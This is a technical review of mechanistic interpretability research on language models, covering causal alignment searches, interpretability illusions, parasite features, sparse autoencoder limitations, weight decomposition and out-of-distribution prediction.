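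They got similar results for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. A swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but the effect disappeared when they removed the disconnected part of the direction. This may explain why earlier work could edit a fact by changing a layer's weights even when the layer did not seem to store that fact.

### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues call these directions an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that a good direction can also have a disconnected part, and they show this with one of Makelov and colleagues' example networks. The network turns an input x into three activations, (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Both sides treat h₃ as the neuron that carries x.

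With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, swapping h₃ changes the activations to (1, 0, 5) and the output to 5. A swap along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is again 5. But the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part too, because the output doesn't change if h₃ rises by 2 while h₂ falls by 1. Without that part, the direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and Wu and colleagues calculate that a swap along it gives an output of only 1.8. The test would therefore reject h₃, even though everyone agrees it is the right neuron.

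That figure depends on a choice of scale. The direction (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter than 1, but Makelov and colleagues' formula requires a length of 1. If we rescale the direction to that length, the swap gives 5 and h₃ passes. The diagonal then passes too, because this network's output depends on only one direction, and removing the disconnected part of either candidate leaves only that direction. The example is too small to test the method fairly. The comparison in GPT-2 is better evidence because hundreds of directions there affect the output.

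Wu and colleagues also object to that evidence. Only 4.2% of answers changed, and because GPT-2 answers correctly more than 90% of the time, they consider this a failure to find anything. A margin can halve without changing the answer, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model often contribute to the same signal, so a part that consistently halves the margin matters even if it can't change the answer alone. Both points are reasonable, and they concern what a search should count as success. The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues learned each direction from a single pair of facts, and a match on one pair supports only the algorithm "give the source's answer". The experiment on names doesn't have this flaw, because it included tests on new names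 and sentence patterns.

The two groups largely agree about GPT-2 itself. Wu and colleagues repeated the search and also found the variable in the residual stream after the eighth layer, with a score of 70%, and almost nothing in the MLP. They traced it mostly to that layer's attention heads, although no single head was enough.

The dispute is about how to describe the direction in the MLP. One could say that the MLP plays no part in the task, or that it contains two signals that normally cancel out until the swap separates them. Makelov and colleagues think the first is more likely, because their argument implies that almost every MLP between two communicating parts of a model contains such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs took part in the task. But they admit that in the three-neuron network, a change of coordinates makes the diagonal the faithful direction and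 turns the other two into a disconnected direction and a dormant one. To call a direction illusory, we have to assume that some boundaries in the network, such as those between MLPs and attention heads, are real. They defend this assumption by pointing out that heads and MLPs tend to do different kinds of work.

### Parasite features

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues argue that an alignment map can create a false variable without using a disconnected or dormant direction. It can join two directions that the model uses for ordinary purposes, one that distinguishes two kinds of input and another that steers the output.

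Their main example is a made-up rule that a verb is singular when its subject is a man and plural when its subject is a woman, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A competent language model has no reason to follow this rule. But it tracks gender, which it needs for pronouns, and some direction in it controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

A made-up example shows how a map can link g and n. Suppose g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, and the model chooses a plural verb when n is positive. All the subjects are singular, so n starts at −2. An invertible linear map can make a swap add twice the difference in g to n. If the base is about a man and the source is about a woman, the difference is 2, so n rises to 2 and the model writes "are". If both are about men, with g at −1.1 and −0.9, n changes by only 0.4 and the verb stays singular.

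Sutter and colleagues prove that such a map exists under three conditions:

1. Some direction separates the two kinds of input, with a clear gap between them.
2. Some direction reliably determines the output once an activation is far enough along it.
3. Inputs of the same kind are close enough together that a single multiplier can carry every swap between kinds across the boundary without carrying any swap within a kind across it.

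The two directions must differ, but they can be unrelated and at right angles. A second theorem covers rotations under stricter conditions. A rotation cannot enlarge a difference, so in this example it could raise n by at most 1, which would leave the verb singular. A rotation would work only if the inputs were further apart.

They tested the invented rule on Pythia-1b, a billion-parameter language model. Their map, only slightly more flexible than a rotation, rotated the activations, applied a linear transformation to two of the rotated coordinates, and swapped one of the results. They trained it on 400 pairs of sentences and tested it on 50 new ones. For two subjects of the same gender, they trained the swap to leave the odds unchanged. With this map, gender strongly controlled the verb across many layers, while with ordinary rotations its effect was weaker and less consistent.

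Rotations are not always safe, though. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best rotation made the targeted verb form about 8 times as likely relative to the other form, compared with about 17 times for the more flexible map. In GPT-2 Medium, the figures were about 13 for rotations and 12 for the more flexible map. Sutter and colleagues leave open whether the rotations in GPT-2 Medium also exploited parasite features.

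### Carrying the one

Unlike that invented rule, carrying the one is a sensible hypothesis about how a real model adds, and a published benchmark includes it. To add 27 and 64, the proposed algorithm adds 7 and 4, records that the result is more than 9, and uses that record to add 1 to the tens digit. If the model uses this algorithm, replacing that record with the one from 18 + 11, where there is nothing to carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81.

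Rotations could not reliably produce this change in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map could, and it worked best in layer 20. To check whether the model uses the two-dimensional subspace the map had found, Sutter and colleagues removed it from the activations and had the model do ordinary addition.

| What they removed at layer 20 | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.1% |
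| The subspace that the map had found | 98.8% |
| Random two-dimensional subspaces (average of ten) | 99.12% |

If the model relied on this subspace to carry the one, it should have got many sums wrong. Sutter and colleagues caution that language models can compensate for parts that researchers remove, as GPT-2 does when it loses its name movers. The small drop is therefore strong evidence, but not proof, that the model doesn't need the subspace.

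Because the map uses only two coordinates, they could also move activations to every point on a plane and record the model's answer. For both the invented rule and the carry, ordinary inputs formed two separate clusters along one diagonal. The answer changed along the perpendicular diagonal, and both clusters lay in the area where it stayed the same. Moving activations from one cluster to the other therefore did not change the answer, even though the clusters differed in the property that was supposed to matter.

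The result was different when Sutter and colleagues trained the same kind of map on real subject-verb agreement, using pairs such as "the key is" and "the keys are". Representations of singular subjects already lay in the region where the model produces a singular verb, and those of plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs. One direction could therefore both distinguish the inputs and steer the output.

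In the most persuasive test on addition, Sutter and colleagues trained maps to make the same record of the carry change the answer by each number from 1 to 9, instead of by 10. All of them worked at least 96.6% of the time. No method of addition would use the carry to change an answer by 3, so the success with 10 is very weak evidence that Llama has a carry variable, though the test doesn't show that it lacks one.

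Right angles are only one sign of a parasite feature. Two unrelated directions could meet at another angle, and Sutter and colleagues define "causally independent" only informally. Their clearest cases are pairs of properties, like gender and verb number, that we already know should be unrelated.

This also matters for the Alpaca study. In its lower-limit algorithm, a swap that changes "the price is above the lower limit" from false to true always makes the right answer yes, because a price below the lower limit is also below the upper one. A swap from true to false always makes it no. A map could therefore reproduce every swap by combining a direction that tracks the comparison with one that pushes the output towards yes. The test with "True" and "False" is evidence against a push towards the particular word "yes", but not against a push towards agreement in general. Wu and colleagues' conclusion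 may still be right, but their score and controls do not rule out this alternative.

### Activations outside the normal range

In the two-neuron example, the diagonal swap produced (0, 1), which no ordinary input produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that such states are common. Suppose a layer's ordinary activations fill a disc of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from its centre. They prove that enough swaps of single coordinates will produce a point outside almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the axes.

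Grant and colleagues also measured how much altered activations differ from ordinary ones in three other methods. One shifts activations by the average difference between two groups of inputs, another replaces them with a reconstruction from learned features, and the third is the search that Wu and colleagues used on Alpaca. All three produced activations that differed from ordinary ones more than two sets of ordinary activations differed from each other. Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't make the methods or their conclusions wrong.

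An unusual activation is harmless if later layers do not use the unusual part, or depend only on whether a value is positive, because the output is then the same as it would have been within the normal range. In the network that copies x, for example, even the correct swap gives (1, 0, 5), although the first and third activations are always equal in ordinary runs. The mismatch has no effect because the output does not depend on the first activation. But an unusual activation can also switch on a pathway that the model does not normally use, and that pathway may happen to give the answer the researcher predicted. The unusual activation may also change behaviour only in contexts that the experiment does not test.

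Whether a divergence is harmful depends on the researcher's claim, since a change that doesn't affect the final output can still mislead a researcher about the layers in between. Grant and colleagues present a partial remedy as a first step. During the search, they add a penalty that keeps altered activations close to ordinary ones. The penalty reduced the divergence in the Alpaca experiment without lowering accuracy, and a modified version improved results on unfamiliar inputs in artificial tasks.

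The penalty might not prevent parasite features. The steering direction for verb number is active in ordinary sentences with plural subjects, so a swap based on gender can produce an activation that is normal for the model but not for that sentence.

### Controls for a search

These results suggest several controls, but each has a gap that a false match could get through or a true one could fall into.

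| Control | What it can expose | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Run the same search on an untrained model | Matches that the search can create by itself | Misses parasite features that depend on directions learned in training |
| Test on new inputs, wording and answer words | Matches that fit only the training examples | Misses parasite features that join two general directions |
| Remove the disconnected part of the direction | Effects that depend on a dormant pathway | Misses pairs of directions that the model uses for other purposes |
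| Use the same kind of map to search for a variable the model should not have | Maps that are too flexible | Shows that a match is weak evidence, not that it is false |
| Remove the subspace and repeat the ordinary task | Variables that the model does not need | Can reject a real variable if the model compensates |
| Compare altered activations with ordinary ones | Swaps that create unusual states | Can flag harmless swaps and miss parasite features |

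Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because every layer's contribution has to pass through it. Searching there avoids the problem they found in MLPs, but Sutter and colleagues found the parasite features in the residual stream.

The fourth control, searching for a nonsensical variable, should be used more widely because it takes little extra work and gives the score a meaningful baseline. Unlike a random rotation, which involves no search, it shows how high a score the search can reach when there is nothing to find. For the carry, that baseline was at least 96.6%.

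Passing all of these tests would be good evidence that the model uses a variable, but would not establish that it is the only such variable. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If changing an activation changes how often the model refuses, we know the effect of that change on the prompts we tested, but not whether we have found *the* mechanism of refusal or whether the effect will carry over to new attempts to get around refusals. They add that experiments can at best narrow the possibilities to a group of explanations that predict the same results for every intervention tried. If two properties, such as a text's topic and sentiment, always change together in the data, swapping between those texts cannot show which of them a direction stores.

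The group also includes algorithms that nobody has proposed. Wu and colleagues compared four algorithms for Alpaca, but a fifth could make the same two limit checks and either compute them differently or use the results differently.

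## Decomposition methods: variables learned from the network itself

Distributed alignment search can find only variables that somebody has already thought of. With decomposition methods, a program first splits the network's activations or weights into parts, and researchers then work out what each part stands for. If those parts were the units the network itself computes with, nobody would have to choose the variables.

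### Sparse autoencoders

The most popular of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions in activation space, chosen from a long list. Researchers call each direction a latent or a learned feature. For a text about a blue square, the result might be "1 × blue + 1 × square".

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the two steps. An encoder converts the activation x into a list of strengths f, most of them zero. A decoder then uses the strengths to build a copy of the activation, x̂:

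f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The rule σ sets negative strengths to zero, and in some versions small ones too. The columns of W_dec are the learned directions. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the error in the copy. The second is a penalty for using many features, such as the sum of their strengths. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a less accurate copy. Some versions have no penalty and keep only the k largest strengths.

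The researcher still chooses the length of the list, the sparsity, the layer and the training text, and each choice affects the result. The features can only reflect distinctions that occur in the training text. The layer matters because attention moves information between positions in the text. In Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model, attention has copied a word's first letter to a later position by about layer 17. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that sparsity changed the kind of mistake made by features for first letters, which tended to miss words when few features were active at once and to respond to wrong words when many were.

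### Lists of different lengths

Researchers had hoped that an autoencoder with enough features would find a network's "true features". Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They tested whether autoencoders find such a set by comparing eight of them, with 768 to 98,304 features, on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The error fell each time the number of features doubled, so it did not indicate a natural size for the set.

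To test whether the list of 768 features was complete, the researchers added features to it from the list of 1,536. Of the 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in the shorter list, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features usually made the shorter list's reconstructions more accurate, so the shorter list was missing information rather than just grouping the same information more coarsely.

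To test whether features can be broken into smaller parts, researchers trained a second autoencoder on a list of 49,152 feature directions learned by the first. It rewrote each direction as a combination of about four parts. The parts of the Albert Einstein feature included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given only descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled features from shorter lists. But they accounted for only 55% of the variation in the directions, so many features may contain something that these parts leave out.

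The penalty helps explain why long lists contain such combinations. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes as six directions at right angles. A list of six features can describe every coloured shape, and so can a list of nine, with one feature for each combination.

| List | Features active for a blue square | Strengths | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three colours and three shapes | "Blue" and "square" | 1 and 1 | 2λ |
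| Nine combinations | "Blue square" | 1.41 | 1.41λ |

Both lists reconstruct the activation perfectly, so only the rest of the loss differs, and it is lower for the second list. That list contains neither colour nor shape, even though they are separate variables in this network.

### Absorption

The same pressure can leave a feature on the list but make it unreliable. Chanin and colleagues showed this first in a simulation with four features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them perfectly. When the second occurred only together with the first, the autoencoder learned a feature for the second that also contained the first one's direction, so it could represent both without activating the first feature. They call this absorption and proved that it lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another.

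Chanin and colleagues found a real example in Gemma 2 2B. One feature in the third layer seemed to mean "starts with S", but it did not respond to the word "short". A separate feature for "short" was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the model's first-letter direction as the first feature's was, but it was about five times as strong, so it supplied roughly the same amount of first-letter information. Ablating the "short" feature sharply reduced the model's tendency to name the right letter, but had little effect if they first removed the first-letter part of its direction.

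This could mislead a researcher who treats "starts with S" as a variable. Switching the feature off would have no effect on "short", so the researcher might conclude that the model does not use that word's first letter. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had published. Longer and sparser lists had more absorption. A linear probe identified first letters better than the best feature from any of the lists.

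### Features of untrained networks

Features that people can understand may also reveal little about what a network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. They had another language model describe what activated each of 100 features per autoencoder, then try to identify from each description which words had activated the feature.

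In many settings, the scores for trained and random models were similar. The gap was narrower in larger models. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random code every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The scores therefore seem to depend heavily on each word having a consistent code, which a network provides even before training.

The features did differ between random and trained models. In random models, most responded to one word or a few, such as "small" or "tasks". In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate descriptions. Heap and colleagues do not conclude that autoencoders fail on trained models. A feature for "small" may correctly describe a random network, which does keep different words apart. But being easy to describe is poor evidence that a feature is a variable in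 a learned algorithm.

### Splitting the weights

Other methods split the weights instead of the activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training writes mechanisms into the weights, it is natural to look for them there. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a practical way to do so, which splits each weight matrix W into a sum of simple components:

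W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

As *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) explains, each component reads the activation along one direction, v, and writes the result along another, u.

The hand-built network for hierarchical equality shows how this could reveal variables. Its first-layer weights are the sum of two components. The left component computes x₁ − x₂, adds it to h₁ and subtracts it from h₂. The right component does the same with x₃ − x₄, h₃ and h₄. The table shows the effect of removing them.

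| Input | Normal answer | Without left | Without right | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 2, 2 | True | True | True | True |
| 1, 2, 3, 3 | False | True | False | True |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | True | False | False | True |

In the last row, removing either component changes the answer, but removing both leaves it unchanged. A test that removed both at once would wrongly suggest that neither matters. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) avoid this error by requiring that the components a network does not need for an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the answer. They also require the components to add up to the original weights and to be as simple and as rarely needed as possible.

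The last requirement matters because the same weights can be split in more than one way. They are also the sum of two components that each read both pairs, but the network would then need both components whenever only one pair differed. The requirement therefore favours the split into left and right, which corresponds to the variables of the pair-comparison algorithm, and researchers don't have to propose those variables themselves.

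These rules should also prevent some of the duplication found in autoencoders. An autoencoder can replace a "mathematics" feature with "algebra" and "geometry" features that each include the whole mathematics direction, since only one is active at a time. Weight components must add up to the original weights, so if one were split into two copies, neither copy could perform the component's full function without the other.

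Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed for 38,912 components, but only about 10,000 were used, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text. Many components in the attention layers spanned several heads, which is evidence against treating heads as the natural units. They also used the components to edit by hand how the model predicts emotions.

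The match with the original model was only approximate. The table shows the model's prediction error and how much of its original training is enough to reach the same error.

| Version of the model | Error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All components | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded components partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded components all removed | 2.94 | 12% |

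A deliberate search for harmful combinations did much more damage. The divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25.3 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance to such a search would be desirable. Even so, the result weakens the claim that the "unneeded" components are really unneeded, which was the main reason to regard the others as the model's mechanisms.

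The method assumes that a network has separable mechanisms and uses only some of them on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues remark that one would first have to accept that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks. Researchers also still choose how to weight the five terms in the loss, and Bushnaq and colleagues are not confident that their terms are the best ones. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reduces the computation needed by looking only for the components that process a chosen set of texts, so researchers must also choose the texts.

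### Curved surfaces

Other researchers doubt that single directions are the right units. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found curved shapes, which they call manifolds, for temperatures, ages and colours in Llama 3.1 8B, in addition to the circle of weekdays that others had reported. Nearby points on a manifold have similar meanings. When the researchers moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, such as from Wednesday to Thursday, the model's answers also changed gradually.

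On this view, the whole circle of weekdays is one variable, and an autoencoder can represent it in two ways. A small group of features can span the plane that contains the circle, with the same group used for all seven days. Alternatively, each day can have its own feature, which Bhalla and colleagues call tiling. They trained five types of autoencoder on one layer of Llama and found a mixture of the two, with many overlapping features for each shape. For calendar years, most of the autoencoders had some features that were active for years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

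A surface does not determine the choice of variables either. In the example of years, we could treat the year as a single variable, or the decade and the last digit as two. Both describe the same activations, but we need the second description for an algorithm that adds ten years by changing only the decade.

Intervening on such a variable means moving activations along the surface. Switching off "Wednesday" does not produce "Thursday", and averaging two opposite points on a circle gives its centre, which represents no day. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) cites experiments in which moving activations off their usual surface could destroy a model's fluency. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) also concludes that purely linear concepts are often inadequate, although its experiments cover only numerical tasks. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) proposes a different unit, a local region of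 activation space with a few directions of variation inside it.

Bhalla and colleagues' theory assumes that each activation is the sum of points on a few surfaces, but they do not claim that real networks meet this assumption, and they admit that the word "manifold" is "partly hope". They found most of their shapes by choosing a concept and writing sentences that varied it, so a person had again named the variable. They also developed an automatic method, which groups features that tend to occur together or to exclude one another. It recovered several known shapes and a new one for uncertainty in scientific measurements, but they consider it an unreliable workaround until better tools exist.

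### Concepts identified by changes in behaviour

Researchers can look only for the features that account for a particular behaviour, rather than for every feature in a network. *Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model that reads short biographies and guesses whether each person earns a six-figure salary. The model usually answers yes for lawyers and no for painters. For occupations with medium incomes, such as accountancy, it answers yes more often for men than for women. The biographies therefore fall into four groups, which differ in how likely the model is to answer yes.

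Goyal and colleagues' method compresses the model's activations into a few coordinates that predict the group. A rotated set of coordinates would predict the group just as well, so prediction alone does not identify the concepts. They therefore also assume that each concept is the only one that has to change to get from some group to another. Gender is the only difference between the two middle groups, and occupation is the only concept that has to change between the highest and lowest groups. A rotation would spread each of these changes over two coordinates. They proved that the method recovers the true concepts, except for their order and scale, if this assumption holds and the concepts predict behaviour roughly linearly.

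They tested it on real biographies with activations from Llama 3.1 8B. The score below is 1 when each coordinate or feature tracks only one concept.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.86 |
| Prediction without the added assumption | 0.05 |
| Autoencoder, two features that best predict the group, average layer | 0.08 |
| The same, best layer | 0.49 |
| Autoencoder, best feature for each known concept, best layer | 0.76 |

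The comparison gives their method an advantage, because the autoencoders were not trained on this behaviour. More importantly, the researchers simulated the answers so that only gender and occupation affected them. The test therefore shows that the method can recover these concepts from Llama's activations, but not that Llama uses them to judge salaries. In a second test, on Llama's real refusals, the two coordinates seemed to represent harmfulness and topic, but nobody knows the true concepts behind those refusals. Anyone using the method also has to choose the behaviour, how to group the answers and how many concepts to look for.

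### The case for learned features

Bhalla and colleagues give the best defence of autoencoders, even though they want to replace single directions as the unit of analysis. They argue that an autoencoder that reconstructs activations accurately must preserve their geometry, and that it is a mistake to interpret its features one at a time. If several features tile a surface, two training runs can divide it differently and both be right. This could explain why features vary between runs, which Barez and colleagues list as a known failure of the method. It could also explain why changing a single feature often works poorly, since the change pushes the activation off the surface.

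In the experiment by Leask and colleagues, 879 of the 1,536 features did have a close counterpart in the shorter list, and some pairs were almost identical. Purely arbitrary divisions would be unlikely to recur like this. The simulation by Chanin and colleagues also shows that an autoencoder can exactly recover the true features when they are linear, rare and independent.

These arguments make it likely that many learned features reflect real patterns in the activations, but they give weaker support for treating each feature as a variable. The argument from geometry supports treating groups of features as variables instead, and researchers still have to decide which features belong together. It also does not explain absorption, which occurred in a simulation where every true feature was a single direction. Accurate reconstruction does not determine a unique list of features either, since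 "blue" and "square" together reproduce the activation of a blue square exactly as well as a single "blue square" feature does.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist, and advise researchers to try lists of several lengths and keep the one that suits the task. A learned feature can still be a useful candidate variable. To test whether a network represents colour and shape separately, a researcher can show it a square of another colour, change only its internal representation of colour to red, and check whether it then behaves as it does for a red square.

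## Prediction on new inputs as a test of the chosen algorithm

Researchers usually test a proposed algorithm on the same kind of inputs they used to find it. A harder test is whether the algorithm also predicts what the network does on other kinds of input. Passing this test would be a reason to prefer that algorithm to others that fit the original inputs equally well.

### Two inputs that always agree

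In the online post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, Jørgensen describes an algorithm that passes a causal test although it misidentifies what causes the output. In a slightly simplified version of the example, a system has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. A middle variable copies x₁, the output copies the middle variable, and x₂ has no effect on the output. The two inputs are always equal, so the only possible pairs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

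The proposed algorithm has one input, a middle variable that copies it, and an output that copies the middle variable. Suppose a researcher wrongly matches the algorithm's input to x₂ and matches the other two variables correctly.

| x₁, x₂ | Intervention | System: middle, output | Algorithm: middle, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | None | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 1 | None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 0, 0 | Set the middle to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
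| 1, 1 | Set the middle to 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | None | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | None | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

When the inputs agree, only the first four rows can occur. The algorithm matches the system in all of them, so it counts as a correct abstraction. The mistake appears only in the last two rows, where the inputs differ.

One commenter replied that an explanation should state the range of inputs it covers, which here would be "x₁ = x₂". Networks sometimes learn methods that work on typical inputs and fail on contrived ones, and the commenter wanted to allow explanations of such methods. Jørgensen agreed that the condition would make the algorithm's predictions correct, but not that it would make the explanation good. That seems right, because even if people know when they can rely on the algorithm, anyone who asks which input matters still gets the wrong answer.

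Another commenter pointed out that no set of tests can guarantee what happens on the next input. In Jørgensen's version of the point, an algorithm matches a system on inputs 1 to n. We can then define a second system whose output for input i is

- the first system's output, if i ≤ n
- a fixed value x, if i > n

where x conflicts with the algorithm's answer for input n + 1. The first n inputs can't distinguish the two systems. Anyone who expects the algorithm to hold on new inputs therefore has to assume that real networks are not like the second system.

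### Native and foreign parts

Geiger and colleagues' minimal notion of implementation allows contrived mappings, but they think good explanations should also help us predict behaviour in new circumstances.

Their example is a child who solves hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the pair-comparison algorithm, the child should solve the puzzle just as well with arrows, because only the judgment of whether two arrows match is new and the remaining steps are the same. If the child fails, whatever seemed to represent "the right pair matches" represented, at best, sameness among faces.

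For a network to extend an algorithm in this way, new items must feed into the same variables as old ones. Geiger and colleagues expect this when the algorithm's variables correspond to parts "native" to how the network works, and think it unlikely when the parts are "foreign". The lookup-table map in the toy network is an extreme case of a foreign mapping. It contains the right answers for mixtures of 16 particular inputs, but gives no reason to expect the right answer for an input with a new digit.

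Similarly, if the idle circuit learned to compare arrows only in D₁, its answers would not improve, because D₁ affects nothing. Someone who thought the circuit ran pair-comparison, with D₁ as "the left pair matches", would wrongly expect them to improve.

Nobody has a precise definition of "native". Geiger and colleagues suggest that the idea partly justifies linear maps, but they expect the right restriction on maps to differ between brains and artificial networks and between tasks. Researchers would therefore often have to try a mapping on new inputs to find out whether its parts are native.

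### From memorised answers to general methods

Geiger and colleagues also argue that the short, general algorithms researchers tend to propose may resemble what a network has learned if they compress the task well, because there is evidence that both people and networks learn in ways that favour compact solutions. They cite Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition, the source of the Clock algorithm, as suggestive evidence that algorithmic solutions gradually replace memorised ones as networks begin to generalise.

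Networks trained on brackets show a similar order of events in their behaviour. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. The networks were soon perfect on arrangements seen in training, and became nearly perfect on new arrangements only later. They reached about 75% accuracy on brackets nested more deeply than any in training.

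Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 transformers to accept or reject sequences of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training data. The counting rule accepts a sequence with equally many opening and closing brackets, and the nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to pair with an earlier opening bracket. Both accept "(())" and reject "(()", but only the counting rule accepts "())(". Sequences on which the rules disagree appeared only in the final test.

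Most of the networks followed one of the two rules fairly consistently on the new sequences. But at some point in training, many one-layer networks seemed to judge new sequences by the first bracket alone, and some continued to do so until the end. They could not have been using this shortcut on familiar sequences, because they were at least 99% accurate on those. Li and colleagues suspect that it came from a leftover circuit, which the networks had learned to suppress only on familiar inputs. The shortcut persisted only in networks trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights.

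These results support the idea that training can replace crude methods with general ones, but they don't show which general method to expect. Weight decay made the counting rule more common in networks with one or three layers, and the nesting rule more common in networks with two. We therefore can't predict which rule a network will learn just by assuming that training favors simple solutions, without knowing more about the network.

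### Predicting when a language model will be right

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting failures to generalise as a significant challenge for current interpretability methods. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to detect such failures with causal variables in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They asked whether variables found on ordinary prompts could predict which answers a model would get right on altered ones.

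Huang and colleagues used five tasks, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct: completing a sentence with the right name, checking whether a price is within a range, naming a city's country, answering multiple-choice questions, and refusing to discuss Harry Potter. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and located its variables in the model with distributed alignment search.

Their main method, counterfactual simulation, reuses interchange interventions. In the name task, the variable records which of two positions holds the repeated name. To judge a new prompt, the researchers take the variable's value from the model's run on that prompt and copy it into runs on several prompts that the model had answered correctly. If the model computed the variable correctly, each of those runs should now produce the name that the algorithm predicts. The more often this happens, the more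 likely the model's answer to the new prompt is to be right. Another method, value probing, needs less computation. It trains a linear classifier to read the variable and uses the classifier's confidence to estimate whether the model's answer is right.

They compared these methods with the model's confidence in its answer and with probes trained to predict correctness from activations, such as those at the prompt's last position. Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

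| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Best confidence score | Last-position probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices in another currency | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Names in Chinese | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| City question in another language | 90% → 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Extra option reading "The correct answer is A" | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

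Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten altered versions tested. Tests on ordinary prompts alone would not have shown this advantage. In the price task, the last-position probe scored 0.955 on ordinary prompts, compared with 0.907 for simulation, but fell to 0.627 when the currency changed. In another test, the prompt gave two example cities before asking about a third. When the examples were in Vietnam, confidence and simulation both scored about 0.93. When they were in Suriname, the model made more mistakes and the best confidence-based score fell to 0.74, while simulation stayed at 0.93.

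This is good evidence that variables a model uses carry over to new inputs better than features that merely accompany right answers. It is weaker evidence about which algorithm the model runs, because Huang and colleagues did not compare rival algorithms for the same task. They do suggest that, of two candidates with similar interchange intervention accuracy, researchers might prefer the one that predicts better. Higher interchange intervention accuracy generally went with better predictions, except near the top of the scale. Some variables in early layers had high interchange intervention accuracy but predicted correctness badly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

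### Descriptions that stop working

Friedman and colleagues found that a description can reproduce a network's answers on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In their bracket networks, the second attention layer finds the bracket that needs closing by comparing lists of numbers. They simplified these lists by keeping only the directions in which they vary most, a common first step in interpreting a network, and then ran the simplified network.

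With only four directions, the simplified network made nearly all the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets, but it was often wrong on new arrangements that the original got right. The simplified lists seemed to capture coarse facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, but to lose finer detail that the network needed in harder cases. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar effect in another network. Two directions were enough to preserve an easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on a hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

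By contrast, another simplification would have led a researcher to expect too few mistakes from the original model. Friedman and colleagues made the layer attend to a single bracket instead of spreading its attention. This version matched the original on every test except deeper nesting, where it did slightly better.

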